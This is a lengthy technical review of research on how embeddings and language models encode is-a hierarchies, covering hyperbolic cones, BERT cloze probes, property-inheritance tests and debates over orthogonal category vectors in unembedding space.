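Cones also suit hierarchies in which each concept has few ancestors and many descendants. *Hyperbolic Disk Embeddings for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2019) reversed all of WordNet's links, so that each concept had many ancestors and few descendants, and the best score for cones fell from 93.8 to 75.8 percent. The concepts that matter for safety may not form a tree. A forged invoice, for example, is a deception, a document and often a crime.

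### Rebuilding a hierarchy and finding one

Most of these results show that a vector space can store a hierarchy that someone has already worked out. Vendrov, Nickel, Ganea and their colleagues gave their models a large part of WordNet and tested whether the vectors reproduced it or filled in missing links. These tests don't show whether a model could discover a hierarchy by reading text.

Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, represented each noun as an event in a version of special relativity's spacetime with two dimensions of space and one of time. A hypernym has to lie in its hyponym's past, near enough for light to have travelled from one to the other. They placed the nouns at random and adjusted their times until all the given pairs obeyed this rule. They then compared the result with WordNet and moved any noun whose chain of ancestors was wrong. After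 they had reduced WordNet to one chain per noun, the method reproduced the chains for all 82,115 nouns perfectly. A copy of WordNet's chains would match equally well, so this result doesn't show that the method can find is-a relations it wasn't given.

Le, Roller and colleagues instead tried to discover a hierarchy from text in *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings*. They fitted hyperbolic cones to the pairs that Roller, Kiela and Nickel had extracted with Hearst patterns. These pairs are noisy and incomplete. In one circular chain, an area was a kind of spot, a spot a kind of commercial, a commercial a kind of promotion, and a promotion a kind of area. Nested cones cannot represent a circle of distinct concepts, so the fit must drop at least one of those links. The cones can also add links. The pairs did not link male horse to equine, but they linked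 male horse to horse and horse to equine, and the cones supplied the missing link.

On BLESS, the cones had an average precision of 0.81 with 20 dimensions, while the smoothed pattern matrix had reached 0.76 with 300. The cones were slightly worse at picking the more general word in a true pair (0.94 against 0.96). On HyperLex, the raw pattern counts still had the highest correlation, at 0.62 against 0.59 for the cones.

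The source of the data mattered more than the shape of the space, because a space that suits trees helps little when the data contains weak evidence of which concept falls under which. On BLESS, even raw pattern counts scored 0.49, compared with 0.19 for the best inclusion measure, while replacing the smoothed matrix with cones added only 0.05. Tifrea and colleagues trained GloVe, a standard method for learning word vectors from nearby words, in hyperbolic space, and their vectors reached a correlation of only 0.34 on HyperLex.

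### Vector length as a sign of generality

Several of these designs make generality visible in a single number, such as a vector's length. It would be convenient if activations worked the same way, but the designs do not even agree on which end of the scale is general:

| Design | How a hypernym differs from its hyponym |
|---|---|
| Gaussian clouds | wider |
| Order embeddings | smaller in every coordinate, so closer to the origin |
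| Boxes | encloses the hyponym's box |
| Inclusion vectors from text | larger in every coordinate, so further from the origin |
| Poincaré vectors and cones | closer to the centre |

A vector's length can also depend on something other than generality. In a Poincaré embedding, a noun moves towards the centre because it has many links. In WordNet this usually means it has many hyponyms, but in other data it may just mean the item is common. Alvarado raises this problem for recommender systems, where popular products connect to many customers and can end up near the centre without being more general.

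As a control, he suggests scrambling the connections while keeping the number for each item fixed, then training again. If hyperbolic space still helps, the benefit probably came from how many connections each item has, and otherwise it came from the structure of the connections. The same control would work for a network of concepts drawn from text.

### Hyperbolic structure in language models

Ordinary language models train without an order penalty or a hyperbolic distance, so any such structure in their activations would have to arise by itself. Chen, Fu and colleagues looked for it in BERT, an early masked language model (*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, 2021). They trained a probe that maps BERT's activations into a Poincaré ball, and it recovered the grammatical trees of sentences better than Euclidean probes did. Those trees connect words within a sentence, such as a verb and its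 object, so the result does not show that BERT arranges dog under animal. The probe itself may also have contributed some of the tree structure.

In *Hyperbolic Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that distances between the models' token embeddings were fairly tree-like, with frequent tokens near the origin and rare ones further out. The same frequency confound that affected inclusion measures could produce this layout, even if the embeddings did not encode is-a relations.

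Other researchers retrain a model to represent a hierarchy. He, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, placed the outputs of pretrained text encoders in a Poincaré ball and trained them to group related concepts and put general ones nearer the centre. The retrained encoders predicted unseen is-a links better than the original models and conventionally fine-tuned ones. Because the encoders were retrained on labelled hierarchies, these results show what an encoder can be taught but do not establish how the original model represented the same concepts.

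Language models built from hyperbolic parts have had mixed results. Alvarado describes a comparison of HELM-D, a hyperbolic model with 115 million parameters, with a conventional model of the same size. HELM-D scored 25.6 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the conventional model scored 23.4. On a test of common sense, HELM-D scored 20.3 percent and the conventional model 20.9. Guessing would give about 25 percent on the first test and 20 percent on the second, so neither difference provides much evidence about hierarchy.

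The clearest test of whether curvature matters comes from models that match images with text. *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares hyperbolic models with flat ones trained on the same data and with the same losses, including one that places images under their captions. On a recall measure based on the ImageNet hierarchy, the larger of two versions of MERU scored 0.735 in flat space and 0.732 in hyperbolic space. Another model, HyCoCLIP, scored 0.738 in flat space and 0.747 in hyperbolic space. According to Alvarado, the flat models also developed a similar ordering by distance from the centre. The ordering therefore came mostly from the training signal that rewarded it.

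A language model's usual training contains no such signal, except to the extent that predicting text rewards it. Alvarado proposes to test hyperbolic language models by holding word frequency and sentence length fixed while varying how specific a concept is. Ordinary activations need the same control. If "deception" has a shorter vector than "forgery", a researcher should first check whether equally common words that differ in generality show the same pattern. Even if they do, only a test that depends on both concepts, like those used with cones and boxes, could show that the model places forgery under deception.

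## Testing early language models for category knowledge, 2019–2024

Because a language model learns to fill gaps in sentences, researchers can test its knowledge of categories by leaving out the category word and checking what the model puts there. Most early tests used BERT, whose two main versions have 110 million and 340 million parameters. Language models have become much better since then, so scores from before 2025 don't show how well current models perform.

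### One vector for each use of a word

Unlike word2vec, BERT gives a word a new vector each time it occurs. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) measured how much context affects this vector by testing how well they could infer a word's semantic class from it.

A researcher comparing "dog" with "animal" has to choose a sentence for each word and a layer to take the vector from. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020) found more general knowledge about words in the lower layers, but it was spread over several of them. Fill-in-the-blank (cloze) tests avoid these choices because they use only the model's output.

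### Completing "A robin is a ___"

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT on 18 nouns and nine categories, such as bird, tool and vegetable, from a 1983 experiment on people. When completing sentences such as "A daisy is a ...", the smaller version of BERT gave the right category as its first choice for 39 percent of the nouns, and the larger version did so for 44 percent. Both versions always had the right category among their top five choices. Every wrong first choice repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy".

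She then compared the probabilities of a matching category and a mismatched one, with and without "not". After "A robin is a ___", both versions of BERT gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree", and they favoured the matching category for every other noun too. After "A robin is not a ___", they wrongly favoured the matching category every time. An electrical response in people's brains about 400 milliseconds after a word is also insensitive to "not".

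BERT did better on negative sentences that people might say. In sentences like "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", the larger version always favoured the true completion. Ettinger suspects that such statements are more common in the training text. The result for robins suggests that BERT was relying on the association between "robin" and "bird", which is the same in affirmative and negative sentences.

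### Singular and plural

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) expanded the test to 576 nouns in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*. BERT's first choice was right for only 23 percent of them, and the right category was among its top five for 49 percent. Some answers counted as wrong were true, since a noun can have several hypernyms. Others came from the noun's spelling, as in "A penknife is a pen".

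To avoid penalising other true answers, they also had BERT choose from the nine categories only. They reasoned that a model with systematic knowledge of the relation should do equally well on "A robin is a ___" and "Robins are ___". For comparison, they gave BERT the noun without a sentence, and also picked the category whose word2vec vector was closest to the noun's:

| Percentage correct, 576 nouns | Singular | Plural | Both |
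|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full sentence | 67.5 | 44.1 | 36.6 |
| BERT, noun alone | 30.6 | 39.8 | 20.7 |
| word2vec, closest category | 60.6 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| Always the most common category | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |

BERT chose "trees" for "Cars are ___". The full sentence added 37 points in the singular but only 4 in the plural, so most of BERT's advantage depended on the singular wording. In the plural, even picking the closest word2vec vector worked better than BERT.

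Memorised sentences may explain part of this. When Wikipedia contained the pair in the form "[hyponym] is a [hypernym]", BERT was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent overall. But pairs that appear in this form may also be more common in other sentences.

Ravichander and colleagues also trained a small neural network to detect is-a pairs from BERT's vectors for the two words. Its input included the elementwise product of the two vectors, so it could compare the words directly. The false pairs were hard, such as a bird paired with another category of animal. The network was right 92.8 percent of the time on new hyponyms of categories from its training data, but only 58.5 percent when the categories were new too. Guessing would give 50 percent.

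This differs from the lexical memorisation in earlier classifiers, because a network that received only the hypernym did no better than guessing. The network that received the full input seems to have learned to recognise birds, fish and tools separately, without learning a general test for whether one concept falls under another. The data also had only nine categories, which gave the network few examples for learning such a test.

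### Hearst patterns as prompts

If a language model learns is-a relations from sentences that state them, Hearst's patterns should be good prompts. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, tested this on the smaller version of BERT with 863 nouns from 25 categories. In the table, "robin" stands for any of the nouns, and the last column leaves out BERT's repetitions of the noun itself:

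| Prompt | First choice correct (%) | Without repetitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a type of ___ | 16.2 | 31.4 |
| A robin is a ___ | 30.3 | 38.7 |
| My favorite ___ is a robin | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| a ___, such as a robin | 48.3 | 50.3 |
| A robin is a ___. So is a sparrow. | 51.7 | 57.4 |

Hearst's "such as" did much better than the plain sentence. "Type of" states the relation most explicitly but did worst, probably because it is less common in the training text. For "mauve", it produced "wine", "coffee" and "grape", things that may be mauve. Adding a sibling, another noun from the same category, helped most, but Hanna and Mareček had used the answer key to choose it. When they instead used the noun's nearest neighbour among static word vectors, the score fell from 51.7 to 41.2 percent.

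Some of these differences came from the scoring. BERT completed the "such as" prompt for "embezzlement" with "felony", which is true but was not the listed answer. Hanna and Mareček checked by hand 100 answers that had been marked wrong for each of two prompts. They estimated that the real accuracy was about 66 percent for "such as" and 76 percent for "My favorite", which reversed the order of the two prompts.

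Common phrases also influenced the answers. On a harder set of 1,500 terms that included many names, BERT often answered the "such as" prompt with "few", as in "a few, such as Minneapolis". With the "my favorite" prompt, its first choice was "word" for 305 of the terms. BERT was completing sentences plausibly, which did not always require a hypernym. Jain and Espinosa Anke (2022), in *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models*, also found that the choice of prompt determined how well models could build taxonomies.

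The pattern results from 2018 gave reason to expect this dependence on wording. Because of this dependence, one failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a category. A model might fail to call a forged invoice a deception when given one prompt but succeed when the prompt is reworded.

### Passing properties from category to member

Knowing that a robin is a bird is useful mainly because of what can be inferred from it. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested whether 22 language models applied a category's properties to a new member. It compared the probability the models gave a phrase such as "can fly" after two contexts, only one of which made the phrase true.

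The models first had to attribute properties to familiar concepts. They did well when the two concepts were very different, such as a bear and a bottle for "can breathe". Accuracy fell by as much as 25 points when the concepts were similar, such as a walrus and a shark for "is a mammal". Hypernymy detection had likewise looked easier when the false pairs were random.

Misra and colleagues then introduced invented animals, using nonsense words like "wug" and "dax". These are the average scores on the animal sentences, where guessing would give 50 percent:

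| Sentences compared | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A robin/penguin can fly. | 67.1 |
| A wug is a robin/penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9 |
| A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug/dax can fly. | 59.2 |
| A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug/dax can fly. | 47.2 |

A model can pass the second test without using inheritance, by associating "robin" with "fly". On items where the models got the familiar animals wrong, they still got 41 percent of the wug versions right, which suggests that some successes had little to do with knowing the property. The last two tests mention both familiar animals, so the model has to keep track of which new animal is which.

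A model that always gave the property to the last animal introduced would score 100 percent on the third test and 0 on the fourth. The average score over the two tests was only 53 percent. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 26 points below chance on the fourth test, even counting only items where it got the familiar animals right. The largest GPT-3 model also scored below chance on a smaller set. Within the GPT-style families, the order of the animals misled larger models more.

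### From answers to vectors

A model could complete "A robin is a ___" correctly because it has memorised the sentence, because "robin" and "bird" are closely associated, or because it represents birds in general and treats robins as one kind of bird. Hanna and Mareček concede that prompting can't separate understanding from memorisation, and Misra and colleagues describe behavioural tests as correlational. They suggest examining a model's representations or intervening on them.

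In *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, Lin and Ng (2022) tested whether BERT's vectors are consistent with transitivity, using 666 chains such as humanoid, automaton and artifact. They classified each pair of concepts by finding the most similar pair in their training data. When this method accepted both direct links in a chain, it accepted the implied link 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.2 percent over all chains. This may not show that BERT represents transitivity, because the classifier will tend to accept the implied link anyway if "humanoid" resembles known hyponyms and "artifact" resembles known hypernyms.

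Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models with Hierarchy Properties*, tested whether distances between vectors matched distances in WordNet. They gave each model a concept's name and definition, averaged the resulting vectors, and compared concepts by cosine. A concept should be closer to its parent than to its grandparent or sibling, for example. The table shows how often this held, with the average over six such comparisons in the last column:

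| Percentage of comparisons correct | Parent before grandparent | Parent before sibling | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText, static word vectors | 79.7 | 49.9 | 60.3 |
| BERT, smaller version | 75.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT | 73.2 | 37.2 | 53.3 |
| RoBERTa trained to predict hypernyms | 59.9 | 22.4 | 37.7 |
| S-MPNet, trained to compare sentences | 85.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

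In BERT, a word's vector was usually closer to those of its siblings, the other members of its category, than to that of its parent category, as Baroni and Lenci had found with word counts. RoBERTa's vectors matched the hierarchy less well after training on hypernym prediction. A model can therefore learn to answer questions about a hierarchy correctly without the distances between its vectors matching that hierarchy.

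A model's vectors may contain category information even when the distances between them reflect it poorly. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Limisiewicz and Mareček used about twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors to predict a word's depth in WordNet and its distance from other words there. Cosine over all 768 dimensions could easily miss information held in so few. However, depth alone measures only how general a word is, and it may be related to word frequency.

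### Tests of more recent models

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3, BERT and RoBERTa with people on six relations, including hypernymy. People did significantly better on all six, and Llama 3 did not consistently beat the older models. The comparison somewhat favoured people, because they were told to answer with nouns, while the models could choose any word in their vocabulary.

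By 2026, some studies were using hypernymy as a preliminary check. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can apply categories learned from text to pictures. It first tests two small Qwen3 models on 16,903 yes-or-no questions about hypernyms. Only 2,040 have the correct answer "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would be 88 percent accurate. The study therefore uses macro F1, which gives the two answers equal weight.

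*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) tests 17 models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on identifying the relation between two dictionary definitions. In preliminary experiments, replacing technical terms in the prompt with plain descriptions, such as "is a part of" for "meronym", made no significant difference. This is only one kind of rewording, but it suggests that the models depend less on exact phrasing than BERT did.

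Recent models can also extend taxonomies. *ReLTEx* (2026) hides some concepts in a taxonomy and has language models suggest new ones under the remaining parents. It used human judges because a valid suggestion may be missing from the reference taxonomy, and they found that the suggestions often recovered or closely matched the hidden concepts. Training on the reference taxonomy itself also helps. According to *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models* (2025), a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on WordNet had achieved the best results in finding hypernyms in several domains and languages.

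In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented categories to control for memorised facts about properties. They arranged eight things with nonsense names in a tree, where things on closer branches shared more properties. They then mixed sentences about these properties into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models with up to 7 billion parameters.

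One further property appeared in the training text with only one of the eight things. After training, the models gave that property a higher probability for the thing's closest sibling than they gave to properties seen only on other branches. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text. It was also smaller in larger models trained on the same data, perhaps because they memorised each fact separately.

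The training sentences never named the categories, so the models must have grouped the things by their shared properties. A model might group an unnamed kind of deception with familiar kinds in the same way, if texts describe them similarly. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, clustering the vectors from the eighth of 16 layers recovered the whole tree. But clustering only groups similar vectors, so the model may not represent each category separately from its members.

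## Category geometry in output vectors, and its explanation by word co-occurrence, 2024–2026

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) gave each category its own vector, which clustering need not do when it groups robins with sparrows. They worked with unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score possible next tokens. On their account, the vector for a specific category equals the vector for the general category plus a vector perpendicular to the general one.

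### Choosing an inner product

A model's predictions do not determine the angles between its unembedding vectors. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and the final activation is (2, 1). The tokens then score 3 and 1. Multiplying the first coordinate of both token vectors by 10 and dividing the activation's first coordinate by 10 leaves the scores unchanged, but raises the cosine between the token vectors from 0 to 0.98.

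Park and colleagues therefore needed a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. They used the causal inner product from an earlier paper, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, which makes the directions for concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. For example, a model can switch from English to French without switching from "king" to "queen", so the direction for language should be perpendicular to the direction for sex.

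In practice, they approximated these coordinates by whitening the unembedding vectors, which means subtracting the vocabulary's average vector and transforming the results so that all coordinates had the same variance and were uncorrelated. A compensating adjustment to the activations keeps the model's predictions the same.

### A vector for "is an animal"

The earlier method needed pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "man" and "woman". "Dog" has no non-animal counterpart, so Park and colleagues defined the animal vector by its effect in steering: adding it to the final activation must make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of words for different kinds of animal. If adding it also made mammal words more likely relative to bird words, the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

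Adding a vector raises each token's score by the inner product of that vector and the token's unembedding vector. If "dog" had a larger inner product with the animal vector than "cat" did, steering would favour dogs over cats. All animal words must therefore have the same inner product, b. All other words must share a value too, and a suitable choice of origin makes it 0:

animal vector · g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 if it is not

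Here g(y) is the whitened unembedding vector of token y. Under this rule, as in WordNet, an ostrich is exactly as much a bird as a robin is. The rule gives each vector a definite length as well as a direction, which makes it possible to subtract one concept's vector from another's.

A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish then corresponds to a polytope, a shape with one concept's vector at each corner. Three alternatives form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, provided the model can vary their probabilities freely. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish were on one line, any step along it that made fish more likely would also change the relative probabilities of mammal and bird.

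### Why the step from parent to child is at right angles

Park and colleagues count mammal as falling under animal if every mammal word is also an animal word, which is inclusion of cases. The right angle follows in four steps:

1. The animal vector has an inner product of a with every animal word, the mammal vector has one of m with every mammal word, and both have 0 with all other words.
2. The difference, mammal minus animal, therefore has an inner product of m − a with mammal words, −a with other animal words, and 0 with everything else.
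3. Adding this difference favours mammals over other animals, without favouring one mammal over another. It represents the contrast between mammals and other animals.
4. This contrast lies within the animal category, so adding the animal vector must not affect it. Under the causal inner product, the two vectors are therefore perpendicular.

For example, let the vectors for animal, mammal and bird be (2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), whose inner product with animal is 0. Mammal and bird share the animal component, so their cosine similarity is 0.80. As in an order embedding, the vector for mammal contains the attributes of animal and adds its own, although the word list for animal contains the word list for mammal.

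Unlike cosine similarity, this test depends on which concept is treated as the parent. The cosine between the supposed parent and the step is −0.45 if mammal is wrongly treated as the parent of animal, and −0.32 if mammal is treated as the parent of bird. The ideal geometry would therefore distinguish an is-a pair from a reversed pair or a pair of siblings.

### Tests on WordNet concepts

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. For each concept, they collected the single-token words for it and for everything below it in the WordNet hierarchy. Most tests used the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, each with an output vector of 2,048 coordinates. They repeated the noun tests on the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3.

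Park and colleagues estimated a concept's vector by finding a direction along which its words had a high average relative to their spread. They fitted this on 70 percent of the words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, held-out members scored close to 1 for most concepts, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out members also scored close to 0. The words in a typical WordNet category therefore have something in common in Gemma's vectors.

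They then added the difference between two general concepts and measured its effect on pairs of words. The table gives the average change in the difference between the two words' scores, with the standard deviation across pairs:

| Vector added | Effect on that contrast | Contrast within one category | Effect on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
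| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The average effect on mammals against reptiles is close to zero, but the spread is 1.22, and a change of that size multiplies or divides the odds by more than 3. The vector therefore still raises the odds of some mammals over some reptiles. The test is also less demanding than steering usually is, because the change depends only on inner products between stored vectors, not on the text, and because Park and colleagues tested the vectors on the same words they had used to estimate them.

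To test the main prediction, they computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. It was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy in both models, and for verbs in Gemma. But when they centred the vectors without whitening them, the cosine was no longer close to 0.

### Right angles in nonsense categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique of the paper's first version, argues that this geometry appears almost everywhere. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.02, so unrelated vectors are usually nearly perpendicular. Whitening brings them even closer to perpendicular because it removes correlations between coordinates.

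The critique first considers a model with at least as many coordinates as tokens, where whitening could make all the tokens perpendicular. Any invented hierarchy would then show the expected perpendicular pattern. Suppose the letters a, b and c are "bleggs", and only a is a "lant". If each concept's vector is the average of its letters' vectors, the inner product of blegg with lant is 1/3, and the inner product of blegg with itself is also 1/3. The step from blegg to lant is therefore perpendicular to blegg, although neither concept means anything. (The critique adds the letters' vectors instead of averaging them, which would make the inner product of that step with blegg −2 instead of 0.) Gemma has about 125 tokens for every coordinate, so the argument can hold only approximately for Gemma.

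The critique also reports three controls, run with the original code:

- In a hierarchy of emotions, words for joy were centred near 0 on the sadness axis. The critique had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites.
- Five nonsense categories, each with about 100 unrelated things, showed the same right angles and formed the same kinds of polytope. One of them included a toaster, a penguin and a submarine.
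- Random, untrained unembedding vectors also produced both patterns.

The polytopes are the weakest part of the original evidence. A few points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form the corners of a polytope, because only a very precise alignment would prevent it. Park and colleagues also made the stronger prediction that each category's words would gather at its corner, and Gemma's words did so with some scatter.

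A reader of the critique noticed another problem with one of the original plots, which showed mammal words scoring highly on both an animal axis and a mammal axis. The data used to define both axes included mammal words, so their high scores were almost guaranteed.

### Random parents and shuffled words

Park, the paper's first author, replied in the comments that no vector for joy had been estimated for the emotions plot. Joy and sadness may also be concepts that a model can vary independently, since some contexts make both kinds of word more likely. If so, their vectors should be perpendicular rather than opposite. But Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the second version of the paper added two.

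One baseline replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, which moved the cosine far from 0. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any two vectors would pass. However, unrelated concepts would fail whatever the model had learned about hierarchy. If the vectors for "dog" and "furniture" are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting furniture from dog gives a vector whose cosine with furniture is −0.71. Random parents therefore make false pairs that are easy to reject, like the random nouns in BLESS. Siblings and reversed pairs would have been harder.

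The other baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, and the cosine stayed close to 0. Park and colleagues explain this with a child concept containing "dog", "sandwich" and "running" and a parent that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose the six words have perpendicular vectors of length 1. The parent's average contains 1/6 of each word's vector, and the child's contains 1/3 of each of its three. The step from parent to child is then +1/6 for the child's words and −1/6 for the others, so its inner product with the parent is 0. With such vectors, the step is at a right angle to the parent's average whenever the parent's set of words contains the child's.

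To break this inclusion, Park and colleagues drew 70 percent of each concept's words independently, so that some of the child's words were missing from the parent's sample. The real vectors still gave cosines close to 0, while the shuffled ones fell to about −0.2. A drop of that size is what perpendicular words would produce. If concepts are plain averages and the parent has r times as many words as the child, the expected cosine is:

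−0.3 / √(r − 0.4)

This is −0.24 when r is 2 but only −0.10 when r is 10, so the control is weaker for very broad parents, where even shuffled words come close to passing.

The real vectors probably pass the test because a mammal word missing from the parent's sample still resembles the animal words in it. This answers the objection that the result comes only from high dimensions or overlapping word lists. But the distributional hypothesis also predicts resemblance within a category from word counts, so a language model may be able to produce it without any special mechanism for hierarchies.

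### Co-occurrence and distance in WordNet

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, tested this explanation. They started from the assumption that words with fewer is-a links between them in WordNet occur near each other more often. To measure this, they counted words within 16 places of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight, and compared the probability of each pair with chance:

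M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / {½ [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]}

This is close to PMI when a pair's frequency is near chance, but it always lies between −2 and 2. They kept only the 11,735 words that were a single token in Gemma and had one clear sense in their vocabulary. They also gave each concept a single parent so that WordNet became a tree.

The average of M fell roughly exponentially with the number of links, d, between two words. Nava and Wyart fitted this curve:

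f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

| Links between words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(d) | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

By the definition of M, a value of 0.57 means that words one link apart occur together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, compared with about 1.2 times for words two links apart. These are averages, and individual pairs can be far from the curve. M still fell with distance when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose nearest shared ancestor was at the same depth.

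### Splitting a tree from coarse to fine

A tree of seven words illustrates the effect on word vectors. "Organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The values of f(d) for all pairs form a seven-by-seven table. "Flower" and "tree" are two links apart, so their entry is f(2) = 0.17.

An eigenvector of this table assigns each word a value so that multiplying the values by the table only rescales them, by a factor called the eigenvalue. In word2vec-style embeddings, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the words differ most, apart from any component they all share.

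Consider a pattern that assigns 1 to flower, −1 to tree and 0 to the other words. Multiplying it by the table gives 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80 for flower and −1.80 for tree. Plant gets 0.57 − 0.57 = 0, and the other four words also get 0 because each is equally far from flower and tree. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80.

The same calculation gives a larger eigenvalue for plants against animals, because words on the same side reinforce one another. Plant keeps most of its own value and gains from flower and tree, while the distant animal words take little away. The four largest eigenvalues are:

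| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The top pattern varies only with depth in the tree. The next separates plants from animals, and the last two make the finer splits. The remaining three eigenvalues are smaller, at 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06.

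Nava and Wyart prove two theorems that extend this to any complete binary tree in which the matrix entry for two words depends only on the distance between them. The first is that every eigenvector can be chosen so that it either has the same value for all words at the same depth, or has opposite values on the two branches below one word and is 0 everywhere else. The proof uses the fact that swapping two branches below a word leaves all distances unchanged. A word outside the two branches is equally far from matching words in each, so their opposite values cancel, as they did for flower and tree.

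The second theorem orders these patterns by eigenvalue. If f is always positive, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth pattern whose values are all positive. The leading contrast for a taller subtree has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a shorter one, so broad divisions come before narrow ones. This is because the calculation for the taller subtree contains the calculation for the shorter one and only adds levels. If f is positive and also falls with every step, each leading contrast has a single sign on each side, so it separates one branch from the other.

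The theorems also hold when every word has three or more children, but they require a regular tree. In WordNet, sibling branches differ in size and shape, so the patterns can hold only approximately.

### Comparing the prediction with real vectors

For a larger test, Nava and Wyart sampled complete binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each root word. They compared the predicted eigenvectors with those from Gemma's unembedding vectors and from word2vec-style embeddings computed from the Wikipedia counts.

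Nava and Wyart measured how much of the space spanned by the top k actual eigenvectors lay inside the space spanned by the top k predicted ones. A perfect match scores 1, and a random subspace scores k/15 on average. Comparing eigenvectors one at a time would have been misleading because when two eigenvalues are equal, as for flower–tree and bird–fish, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. Small irregularities in the data determine which mixture appears.

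Both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled vectors, for trees under "organism" and under the more abstract "cognition". Only 21 root words had enough descendants for 15-word trees, but 144 had enough for seven-word trees, and for most of those the match was still better than with shuffled vectors. That shuffle rearranged the word vectors within each tree, so a tree could not beat it merely because its words were related.

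The match also held for Gemma's vectors without whitening, unlike the right angles that Park and colleagues found. Coarse-to-fine splitting is therefore less likely to be an artifact of the coordinates. The match was much weaker in the middle layers, so claims about those layers need separate evidence.

Nava and Wyart then repeated the right-angle test on artificial vectors built from the curve f(d) and distances in WordNet, without a language model. They estimated each concept's vector by the same method, including the independent 70 percent samples. The cosines again gathered near 0, though not exactly there, and substituting random parents moved them away from 0. On these tests, the artificial vectors varied more than Gemma's.

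This shows that co-occurrence that follows the hierarchy is enough to produce the pattern, but Gemma's vectors may have arisen another way. Nava and Wyart say that extending their theory to the training of language models remains a challenge. The artificial vectors contain WordNet's structure by design and lack the irregularities of real counts. Running the right-angle test on the vectors computed from Wikipedia would have been a more direct check.

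### What a symmetric statistic leaves out

M(i, j) equals M(j, i) because the counts combine both word orders. "Animals such as dogs" and "dogs are animals" both contribute to the same number. As with cosine similarity, you can't tell from this number which word is the hypernym.

The loss is complete in a smaller hierarchy with only *organism*, *plant*, *flower* and *tree*. *Organism*, *flower* and *tree* are each one link from *plant* and two links from one another, so they have identical places in the table. No calculation on the table could show that *organism* is the hypernym of *plant* while *flower* and *tree* are its hyponyms.

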